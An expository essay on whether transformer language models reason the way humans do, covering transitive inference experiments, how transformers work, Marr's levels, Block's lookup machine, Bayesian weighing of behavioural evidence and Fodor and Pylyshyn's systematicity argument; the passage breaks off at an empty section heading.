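# Can neural networks reason the way humans do? Architecture, behaviour and the evidence from inside the models

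## The question, and how transformers differ from brains

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue a passage of writing by training on very large collections of text. People use them to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, and the models now do as well as people or better on many tests of reasoning. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of artificial neural network whose design has little in common with a brain's. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what follows from that difference. Some hold that a transformer cannot reason the way humans do. Others claim only that correct answers from a transformer are weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than correct answers from a person would be.

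### One answer, two procedures

Four people compare their heights. Max is shorter than Leo, Zoe is shorter than Owen, and Owen is shorter than Max. Is Leo taller than Zoe? An adult will say yes after a moment's thought, and a current language model will give the same answer. Psychologists call this transitive inference, which means concluding that A is above C because A is above B and B is above C. What would make it true that the person and the model reasoned in the same way? Giving the same answer is not enough, because more than one procedure produces it. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe two such procedures in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*.

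A solver can chain the premises, going from Leo to Max, from Max to Owen and from Owen to Zoe. Russin and colleagues call this the algebraic strategy. In their geometric strategy, the solver has already learned a ranking that places each item on something like an internal ruler, and gets the answer from a single comparison of two positions. People use this strategy to tell at once that a windmill is bigger than a toaster, though few have ever compared the two.

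The strategies should produce opposite patterns of error. Let d be the number of premises that separate the two items. If a solver chains the premises and completes each step correctly with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^d, which falls as d grows. Suppose the solver instead uses a ruler on which neighbours are one unit apart, and each remembered position has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The comparison is then correct with probability Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises with d because distant items are harder to confuse. Psychologists call the rising pattern the symbolic distance effect, and have long known of it in both people and animals.

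Russin and colleagues looked for both patterns. Forty people learned one ordering of seven items from feedback. When tested on pairs of these items with no useful premises in view, they were more accurate the further apart the items were in the ordering. When tested on new items with the premises on the screen, they were less accurate and slower as the distance grew. Language models behaved similarly when asked about familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and invented ones, such as the heights of named people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orderings and fell for invented ones.

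When people reason from new premises, they show the pattern that logical chaining predicts. This conflicts with a common view. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, writes that people and animals solve transitive inference with a mental number line and not by logical chaining. The classic experiments behind that view taught subjects the neighbouring pairs beforehand, which gave them the chance to form such a line.

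### The impossibility claim and the evidential claim

A system's architecture is its fixed design, which includes its parts, their connections and their basic operations, but not what it learns. Debates about transformers and brains often treat two separate claims about architecture as one.

The impossibility claim is that the architecture of neural networks rules out reasoning of the human kind. The best-known argument for it is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues that thought needs representations with a combinatorial structure. The evidential claim is that when two systems have different architectures, a match in their answers gives less reason to think that they compute in the same way. Someone who watches a classmate solve the height problem assumes that the classmate has the same mental equipment. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical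 Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) makes the evidential claim about psychological tests. A test designed for people supports conclusions about a capacity only given assumptions about the mechanisms behind human performance, and those assumptions may fail for a language model.

The evidential claim does not entail the impossibility claim. A shopkeeper might have two tills, one mechanical and one electronic, that both print correct totals. The totals do not show that the electronic till carries digits from column to column as the mechanical one does, since it might look up sums in a stored table. But it might also carry digits, and a technician could open the case to find out. Similarly, a transformer might run the same procedure as a person even though its answers alone do not establish this. Finding one such network would disprove the impossibility claim but not the evidential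 claim, because researchers would have needed more than the network's answers to identify the procedure.

Both claims are about reasoning the way humans do, and a network could reason well without doing that. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any departure from the human method shows a lack of real ability. They argue that a network with a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no human adds that way.

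### How a transformer works

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network adds information about the token's position in the text. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. To calculate how much position i should take from position j, the head computes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, then divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. It converts these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them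 to average the values, so position i receives information mostly from positions whose keys match its query. In a model that writes text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The attention heads and the feed-forward network both add their results to the running vector, where later layers can use them.

Millière and Buckner describe one well-studied type of head, the induction head. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head finds the earlier "cat", attends to the word after it and raises the probability of "sat".

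After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

The weights, the numbers that govern these steps, start as random values. During training, the network processes existing text and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The training procedure computes the penalty −log p, which is large when the network gave that token a low probability, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Developers then train the network further. Millière and Rathkopf report that, for models that specialise in reasoning, this stage typically includes training on selected examples of written-out reasoning, as well as reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers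 a program can check. These models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer, and each added token involves another forward pass of computation.

### Architecture and algorithm

Nothing in this description is about height, order or transitivity. A network's weights determine how it uses the operations that the architecture makes available. An algorithm, the step-by-step procedure from input to output, is therefore a property of a particular trained network. Programmers can also start with the algorithm and derive the weights from it. Millière and Buckner describe a language called RASP, whose programs can be compiled into the weights of a transformer.

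Ordinary training can produce either strategy for the height problem. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how often each ordering occurred. Networks that mostly saw a few orderings became accurate on familiar pairs but inaccurate on new premises, while networks that saw all the orderings about equally often showed the reverse. Across a broad range between these extremes, a single network did well on both tests. Networks with the same architecture also learn different algorithms for addition.

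Singh shows how training can lead a transformer to arrange items along a line in rank order. Singh trained a one-layer transformer only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order. If the network decides each comparison from a score s for each item, correct answers about neighbours require s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ γ, for some margin γ. The training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In an idealised version of the network, the arrangement with the smallest penalty puts all the item vectors on one line, in rank order, with equal gaps of γ. The difference between items i and j is then (j − i)γ, so the network also orders distant pairs correctly, by a margin that grows with distance. In the real network, with 15 items, position along the main axis of the vectors correlated with true rank at 0.96. Without weight decay, the same architecture never formed the line. Singh did not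 alter the line to test whether the network's answers depend on it, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

### How brains differ

Connections in the brain run back as well as forward, so activity can circulate while a person thinks. In a standard transformer, a forward pass goes one way through a fixed number of layers, and the model returns to earlier layers only when it starts another pass after writing a token. Neural networks don't have to work this way. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental language model that refines its internal state over repeated iterations before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few iterations the model favoured "jars" for the blank, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

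People also keep learning while they work. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the weights of deployed language models typically stay fixed between releases. They mention a coding assistant whose developers retrain it every few hours, but that training is a separate process that uses data from many users' sessions. A model can still use new information within a conversation, because attention gives it access to the earlier text. Russin and colleagues liken this to working memory in the prefrontal cortex, and they liken the gradual weight changes in training to gradual synaptic changes in the hippocampus and basal ganglia. These analogies concern function, and the wiring of brains and transformers is quite different.

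A brain also belongs to a body, which it has to keep alive and move about. People often use *implementation* to cover everything physical about a system, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, separates a system's causal structure from the functions of an organism and from the system's coupling to an environment. Solving a problem about four heights depends little on having a body, though working out how to get a ladder round a corner might depend on it more.

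Working memory is the difference most relevant to the height problem. People can hold only a handful of items in mind, while a transformer's attention can reach every premise in a text of many thousands of words. Both become less accurate as chains get longer, but possibly for different reasons. A person may forget an intermediate name. Russin and colleagues speculate that a language model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can complete in one pass, or that training seldom finds a one-pass method for long chains. If either is right, the same pattern of errors has a different source in each system, which is the kind of case the evidential claim concerns.

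### Levels of analysis and grades of equivalence

Cognitive scientists often describe what two systems have in common using three levels of analysis from the vision researcher David Marr. The computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the hardware that carries out those steps. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, summarises his example of a cash register, where the top level is the theory of addition, the middle level is the method of adding the last digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is wires and transistors. In the example of Leo and Zoe, the computational level is the relation between two heights, the algorithmic level is the choice between chain and ruler, and the implementation level is the neurons or chips. *From Computational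 Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives an earlier version with four levels, in which the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms, so hardware constrains the algorithm but does not determine it.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a standard for comparing a mind with a model of it. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. The physical material does not matter, since machines with different circuits can support the same basic operations.

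Whether transformers meet Pylyshyn's standard depends largely on which operations count as basic. If only attention and feed-forward layers count, transformers fail by definition, and the impossibility claim is trivially true. The harder question is whether trained weights can combine these components into the operations that human thought uses, much as one computer can emulate another.

Response times, as well as outputs, can be evidence about which algorithm a system uses. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), gives the example of a calculator. If its printing is faint, the explanation is physical. If it takes longer over the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation lies in its methods of calculation. If it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1, it may have stored the answer. Distance effects in transitive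 inference are evidence of this sort, because they concern how difficulty varies between questions. They narrow the choice of algorithm, though several algorithms may still predict the same times and errors. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes from this that research on human mental procedures has to be combined with research on the brain.

Richardson and colleagues think that Pylyshyn's standard asks too much. A transformer and a brain are unlikely to share an algorithm, they argue, and have no need to. They propose an intermediate grade, under which two systems match to the extent that their activity shows seven features:

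- trial and revision of attempts
- return to the same material over time
- tolerance of uncertainty
- response to feedback from the material
- judgement about which problems are worth solving
- accountability to others in dialogue
- change in the solver through practice

Confusingly, they call this grade "strong" equivalence and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence. Their example of a system that falls short is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models built for those tasks. Yet it often still fits the choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use the instructions' meaning.

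Richardson and colleagues' proposal is theoretical and includes no new data. It suits long projects, in which a solver can revise a draft or reconsider the problem, better than questions that take seconds. It deliberately ignores differences in algorithm, so a model could match people on all seven features and still chain premises differently. In Pylyshyn's older usage, by contrast, strong equivalence means using the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

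### Competence, performance and evidence from inside

Even weak equivalence is hard to judge from one set of test scores. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may perform badly. The model that first put "jars" in the blank had the competence to find "glow sticks" but needed more iterations to produce that answer.

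Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, and they have three basic methods for this:

- **Probing** trains a separate classifier to predict some property, such as an item's rank, from the network's internal activity.
- **Ablation** disables a component to see what the network can no longer do.
- **Activation patching** copies activity from one run into another, for instance from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Germany is", to see whether the answer changes from Berlin to Paris.

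Probing by itself shows only that information is present in a network. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an instrument that works out from the ripples on a pond which block letters someone threw in, even though the pond makes no use of that information. Ablation and patching test what the network's answers depend on by changing the network.

Russin and colleagues made such changes for both strategies. In their small transformers, they erased the direction in the internal vectors that encodes a familiar ranking. Accuracy on familiar pairs dropped substantially, but accuracy was largely unchanged when the networks wrote out their steps. They then disabled two attention heads per network that attended to the relevant premises. Accuracy on new premises after step-by-step reasoning fell sharply, while accuracy on familiar pairs did not change. Disabling 32 such heads in the language model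 Qwen3-32B produced the same pattern. These interventions are much stronger evidence for two separate mechanisms than the distance effects alone.

The evidence from brains is coarser. Russin and colleagues cite patients with prefrontal damage who could not put names in order from scrambled premises, and rats with hippocampal lesions that failed at inferences about learned relations. Such large injuries can show that two abilities depend on different regions, but not what steps a healthy prefrontal cortex takes to put the names in order.

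## What behaviour shows when two systems are built differently

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so philosophers have long asked what justifies the assumption that other people think as we do. The traditional answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes it, is an argument from analogy. A man knows from his own case that a burn hurts and makes him cry out. Other people also cry out when burned, and they are "made of the same stuff" as he is, so he concludes that they feel pain too. The analogy depends on similar bodies as well as similar behaviour, and a language model resembles people only in its behaviour.

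### The argument in four steps

The evidential claim can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People infer how others think from how they behave, and the inference depends partly on others having brains like their own.
2. A language model has a very different organisation from a brain.
3. A language model learned from human writing, and this training could make its behaviour look human whatever process produces it.
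4. Therefore, the same behaviour is weaker evidence of human-like reasoning in a language model than in a person.

Some philosophers deny that people infer mental states from behaviour, a view the encyclopedia describes as the criterial solution. That view might settle whether a classmate is thinking at all, but the evidential claim is about procedures, and the view doesn't settle which one she used to compare Leo with Zoe.

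The difference in organisation matters more than the difference in material. An article in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, makes this point about sentience, the capacity to feel. If engineers reproduced a brain's functional organisation in silicon, the new material would be a poor reason to treat the copy differently. Language models are not such copies, because their functional organisation is totally different.

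The premise about training also comes mostly from debates over sentience and consciousness. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that if a mouse behaves as though it feels something, the best explanation is that it does, because a mouse has no idea what people find persuasive. He contrasts this with a language model, whose training data may contain everything it needs to be persuasive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that a language model acquired its behaviour by imitating creatures in pain, whereas no one thinks that an animal acquired its pain behaviour that way.

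Imitation and unfamiliar construction are separate grounds for doubt. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that people should presume that aliens with sophisticated behaviour are conscious, even if they are built differently from humans, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw the presumption for systems designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness.

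This argument applies less to reasoning than to pain. A recording can scream without being in pain, but it can't solve a new problem about heights, because whatever produces correct answers to new problems has to work them out somehow. Imitation is therefore a good rival explanation when a model uses human phrases such as "let me check that" or repeats a mistake that people often make in writing, but a poorer one when the model correctly answers problems unlike any in the training text.

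Imitation also explains only why a model came to behave as it does, not the steps by which it produces that behaviour. An apprentice who copies a carpenter's chairs may end up cutting the same joints, or may find another way to make chairs that look the same. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows for the first outcome when it discusses AI agents that act like conscious beings. Investigators might discover that the agents' mimicry relies on mechanisms functionally equivalent to those in human brains.

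### Block's lookup machine

The best-known example of human-like behaviour from a plainly non-human process is an imaginary machine. The philosopher Ned Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved that idea by defining conversational intelligence, on his opponent's behalf, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

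The machine takes its replies from a stored list of conversations. A typist can produce only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

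This machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might say, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking beforehand, when they wrote the replies. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead.

If Block is right, no amount of sensible conversation guarantees intelligence. He excludes one kind of process, but does not claim that intelligence needs the human kind. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that the two species process information differently. One might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences, while the other first translates the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

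According to Block, the Martians have a certain "richness" of information processing that the machine lacks, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more, but compares himself to someone who, without a full theory of life, can still reject a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive.

Block's example of a chess player is closer to the situation of a language model. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so that in effect they play each other. Jones's games are brilliant, but the intelligence they show is his opponents'. Block thinks that a machine's intelligence would be its own, however, if engineers gave it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. A language model is like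 Jones when it reproduces a worked solution from its training text, but not when it solves a problem that nobody has written about.

Critics have questioned whether the machine shows what Block wanted. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not its internal processing. If so, the example leaves open whether processing matters when behaviour really is the same. Block had considered one difference in behaviour, that a machine with old recordings couldn't discuss the latest news. He replied that a castaway who had missed 25 years of news could still be intelligent. The evidential claim depends little on who is right, because it requires only that different processes can produce the same answers on the tests researchers actually give.

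### How large the table would be

Block needed his machine to be logically possible, not practical. Arithmetic can settle whether a real language model could be such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible texts of 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words). A similar calculation in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, gives 10^400 entries.

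Most of those texts are nonsense, and a sensible table would leave them out, but even much smaller tables are far too big:

| What the table has to cover | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| Every text of two tokens | 2.5 billion |
| Every text of three tokens | 125 trillion |
| Texts of 100 tokens, if only ten tokens make sense at each step | 10^100 |
| One stored reply to everything an interrogator could type in 50 tokens | about 10^235 |
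| Every text of 100 tokens | about 10^470 |

For comparison, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports 70 billion weights for the largest Llama 2 model and 340 billion for PaLM 2. Even if each weight could hold a whole entry, PaLM 2 would have room for every two-token text but not for every three-token text. A model a thousand times larger would have room for every three-token text but not for every four-token text. A network that responds sensibly to a vast range of longer texts must therefore use regularities that many texts share.

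This rules out pure lookup, but not mixtures of lookup and other methods. Block himself suggested that a fairly small set of stored conversations, combined with a bag of tricks, might be enough for a machine to do as well as an ordinary, distractible person. He had in mind the tricks of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

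Neural networks may also rely on memorisation. Millière and Buckner describe networks that learned the correct labels for huge numbers of examples even though the labels had been assigned at random. With no principle to discover, the networks could only have memorised them. Millière and Buckner therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only if the evidence requires it. They compare this with Morgan's Canon, the rule that students of animal behaviour should consider simple explanations, such as reflexes and conditioning, before more sophisticated ones. They conclude that language models do more than retrieve, because the models can also blend patterns from their training into new outputs.

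New problems are the natural way to test whether a system is retrieving stored answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. The paper argues that success on suitable new problems makes it highly implausible that a model is just looking up answers but does not establish what the model does instead.

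Many methods other than lookup also differ from human reasoning. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It stores no replies, and the same equations would work whether she typed for an hour or a decade. Block thinks the computer arguably isn't intelligent and certainly isn't doing philosophy. This case is less convincing than the lookup machine, because an accurate simulation of her brain would pass through states corresponding to every step of her reasoning.

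The particle simulator is also a problem for definitions of intelligence based on economy of storage. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a measure called intelligence density. For a table with m entries of b bits each, this is log₂ m divided by the total storage, mb. The paper's table of 10^400 entries scores about 10^-400. By this measure, Blockhead has almost no intelligence, which is the verdict most people want. But a small program can be unlike a human reasoner too, and a rule about storage is already a rule about what goes on inside a system. Block made this point against opponents who wanted to add a limit on computing resources to their behavioural definition, arguing that they had thereby accepted psychologism.

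### How much weaker is the evidence?

Probability theory can separate the effect of a strange architecture from the effect of imitation. Let H be the hypothesis that a system solved some problems by the procedure people use, and let B be its behaviour. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | B) / P(not H | B) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(B | H) / P(B | not H)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which express how plausible a shared procedure was before anyone saw the behaviour. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the behaviour is if the system uses the human procedure than if it doesn't. The numbers below are illustrative.

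| System | Prior probability of H | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.50 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 0.05 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Language model, allowing for imitation | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

In the second row, a prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 0.34. The behaviour has shifted the odds by the same factor as it did for the person, but the model's prior was much lower.

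Architecture mainly affects the prior probability that a system reasons the way humans do. People can expect a classmate to use a familiar procedure because she has the same kind of brain, but they don't have that reason to expect it of a transformer. Training on human text mainly affects the likelihood ratio. It makes human-like behaviour more probable even when the process is not human-like, which brings the ratio closer to one. Architecture can affect this ratio too, since attention may allow ways of reaching the human answer that a person's working memory would not.

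Experimenters can't do much about the prior, but they can look for behaviour with a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose that one solver orders people by height by chaining the premises, and gets each step right with probability 0.95. Another reads positions off an internal ruler, and remembers each position with a typical error of one unit. When two people are three premises apart, the first solver should answer correctly 86 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent, so one correct answer hardly distinguishes them. At six premises apart, the first should be wrong 26 per cent of the time and the second about once in 90,000 answers. A wrong answer at that distance is therefore strong evidence of chaining, provided that careless slips are rare. Patterns of error can reveal more about a solver's procedure than high scores do.

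Researchers would need a combined likelihood ratio of 190 to bring the language model in the table up to the person's 0.91. One result that favours H by 10 to 1 and another that favours it by 19 to 1 would be enough, if the results are independent. Many tests together provide much less evidence if they share a rival explanation. For example, if a hundred puzzles all have published solutions, memorisation could explain success on every one.

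Centaur is a model that predicts human choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models, with fairly simple prompts and retrieval of relevant material, predicted those choices about as well, in some cases with a statistically negligible difference. If other models can match Centaur this easily, its close fit to human choices isn't strong evidence that it has captured how people choose. The paper concludes that such a fit doesn't establish the underlying mechanism, even when a model's activity also correlates with brain recordings.

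The prior of 0.05 is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks a difficult problem has only a few good solutions will expect very different systems to find the same ones, and will choose a higher prior. So the argument about behaviour depends partly on how much a difference in construction should count.

### Chauvinism and inflated standards

Millière and Rathkopf worry that researchers give too much weight to differences between how networks and humans work. To avoid mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a non-human method can't show real ability, they want researchers to judge a procedure by how widely it works, not by whether it resembles a human one. A giant table of memorised sums would fail this test because it could not handle new ones.

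This criticism does not refute the evidential claim, because that claim is about what we can infer from behaviour, not what counts as competence. Millière and Rathkopf themselves reject naively inferring human-like abilities from good scores.

A related error is to compare machines with an idealised human. Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, a term he introduced in research on animals. Millière and Rathkopf explain it as a combination of human-centred definitions of psychological terms and an exaggerated view of human abilities. For example, people judge that a windmill is bigger than a toaster by comparing their positions in a learned ranking. A critic who says that a model doesn't reason about sizes because it only makes such comparisons would have to either deny that people reason in these cases or accept that the strategy doesn't disqualify the model.

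A natural reply is that researchers have nothing else to compare models with, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what humans write. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with the human case, but they want to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. If someone defines an ability partly by the physical details of brains, it follows logically that silicon systems lack it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

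### Sharks, dolphins and aliens

Animals show that similar abilities can come from different mechanisms. Sharks find prey in water using electroreception, which detects electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. Crows are good at solving problems although their forebrains lack the layered cortex of mammals. These cases support both sides of the debate about language models, because an unfamiliar structure doesn't rule out an ability, but having the ability doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same.

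In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) propose that language models can serve as model systems for research on human language, much as mice do in medicine. The linguist Philip Resnik (2026) responds in *Are Language Models Models?*, taking the shark and the dolphin as a warning and objecting to the proposal at each of Marr's three levels.

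At the level of implementation, he says, modern networks came from a decision to stop imitating biology and optimise performance instead. Functional similarities between these networks and the brain do not make the networks models of how the brain is physically built.

Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to develop similar mechanisms. Resnik's main objection is that language is a collection of very distinct problems, and that even a simple task can be solved with different algorithms. For example, a program can calculate the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, either by repeating a step or by calling itself. He adds that medical researchers choose which animals to study based on known mechanisms. They study tumours in mice because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets because ferrets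 have lung physiology similar to that of people.

Resnik doubts that one elegant computational-level theory will cover everything people do with language, because evolution adds new functions to old parts without redesigning the whole. Even a successful theory would need a biologically plausible account of how a brain carries it out in real time.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution, read nearly everything ever written, and become superb conversationalists within a year. They let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the mechanisms of human thought there. He calls this expectation an "argument from amazingness", which holds that because the aliens do something very human very well, they must do it the way humans do.

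Futrell and Mahowald answered in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (April 2026). They accept that the hardware differs in important ways, but point to similarities between artificial networks and the visual system, and to research that links details of the transformer to theories of working memory in sentence comprehension. They also dispute the view that language is a set of separate problems, arguing that much of the evidence suggests people process grammar and meaning together. They read Resnik's complaint about the computational level as mainly another doubt about algorithms.

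They also like the alien analogy, but find it hard to imagine that studying such creatures would teach scientists nothing about humans. They don't see the shark analogy as a problem either. If dolphin scientists could easily study sharks, they could learn what catching prey requires and whether some more abstract description fits both species.

This reply makes a persuasive case for studying language models, but it doesn't answer Resnik's question about the aliens, because the dolphins would learn a great deal even if the sharks hunted in a completely different way. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may not happen in any given case and that researchers have to check. The two sides disagree about how likely convergence is, which in the Bayesian example is a disagreement about the prior. Neither treats good conversation as proof of a shared mechanism. Resnik is happy to use language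 models as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is in a sentence, because this requires only that they produce plausible text.

A similarity between two systems can be more informative when they have different origins. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a feature of human cognition also appears in systems that developed under different pressures, it may be a general principle of intelligent organisation. Language models are not fully independent of human minds, however, because they learned from text that people wrote. A shared feature is therefore stronger evidence of such a principle when the models could not easily have picked it up from the text alone.

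### Reasoning differently and not reasoning

None of these arguments shows that language models do not reason. Finding that a model uses a different procedure from humans is enough to establish that it does not reason as humans do. To defend the much stronger claim that it does not reason at all, someone would have to say what reasoning requires and show that the model's procedure lacks it. Moving directly from the first claim to the second assumes that only the human procedure counts as reasoning, which is the chauvinism Block took care to avoid with his Martians.

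*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a similar inference. Critics sometimes find a task on which people succeed and models fail, and conclude that models lack the ability altogether. The paper argues that this would follow only if abilities were all-or-nothing, whereas they come in degrees and vary even among people. The objection is fair, but an ability that comes in degrees can still be absent from a particular system.

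What reasoning requires is disputed. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) starts from the idea that inferring is a certain kind of movement in thought, and then considers vision. The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many arrangements of objects, so the early visual system has to infer which one is present. When a person sees a chair, part of her brain has made an inference, but nobody would say that she has made one. Similarly, researchers might find inference-like steps inside a network and still disagree about whether the model itself reasons.

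Millière and Rathkopf's standard of generality avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns what a procedure can do. Suppose one network has memorised the answers to a thousand published height problems, and another solves such problems by a general method no human uses. The two would give identical answers to the published problems, but only the second would still be right if the names and order were changed. By this standard, the second network would be competent at transitive inference even though it doesn't do it as people do.

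## The argument that reasoning needs symbols with structure

A solver that could compare Leo with Zoe but not Zoe with Leo would have a strange gap in its abilities. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought that human minds have no such gaps, so anyone who understands "Ann loves Bob" also understands "Bob loves Ann". In 1988 they argued from this that the mind is not a neural network, except in the sense that a spreadsheet is a pattern of electric charges. How far their argument supports the impossibility claim depends on that exception.

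### Why Ann and Bob can change places

Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the theory that thinking consists of activity spreading through a network of simple units. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human thought is systematic. People who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that thoughts consist of reusable symbols, which the mind combines by rules.
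4. A neural network either lacks such symbols, and leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them, and is then just one way of building a symbol system.
5. Neural networks are therefore no alternative to the theory that the mind works with symbols.

Knowledge learned from a phrase book is unsystematic. A tourist can memorise the Finnish for "Ann loves Bob" without knowing how to say "Bob loves Ann", because each phrase has to be learned separately. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. A speaker may know the word "cat" and not "deciduous conifer", but systematicity concerns how words combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of unrelated abilities "punctate", and claim that no such minds exist, even among animals. An animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square above the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one with the triangle above the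 square.

An older argument for mental symbols assumed that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could deny this, since nobody ever actually understands infinitely many. Systematicity is a more modest premise because it needs only short sentences like the two about Ann and Bob.

The symbols in the third step belong to what Fodor called the language of thought. On this theory, the thought that Ann loves Bob is something like a sentence in the head, with one symbol for Ann, one for loving and one for Bob. A rule that allows any name on either side of "loves" also produces "Bob loves Ann". Reasoning works on the form of these sentences, whatever they are about. For example, a process that turns any thought of the form "P and Q" into P will turn "Ann loves Bob and Bob loves Ann" into "Ann loves Bob".

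Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a simple network in which one node stands for "Ann loves Bob and Bob loves Ann", and its activity excites a second node that stands for "Ann loves Bob". The labels help the reader but don't affect how the network runs, and the first node does not contain the second. Someone could build a network that makes this kind of inference from premises with one, three or five parts but not from premises with two, four or six. A connectionist might propose always including a node for the reversed sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this only stipulates systematicity, without describing a mechanism that produces it.

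Symbols do not quite guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument but admit that a symbol system can have a rule that allows Ann only in first position, so that it could represent "Ann loves Bob" but not "Bob loves Ann". They reply that such a rule would be more complicated and need special motivation, so symbol systems are systematic "by default". The reply is sensible, but it relies on a preference for simple rules as well as on the architecture. A connectionist might find a similar preference in the way networks learn.

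### Binding names to roles

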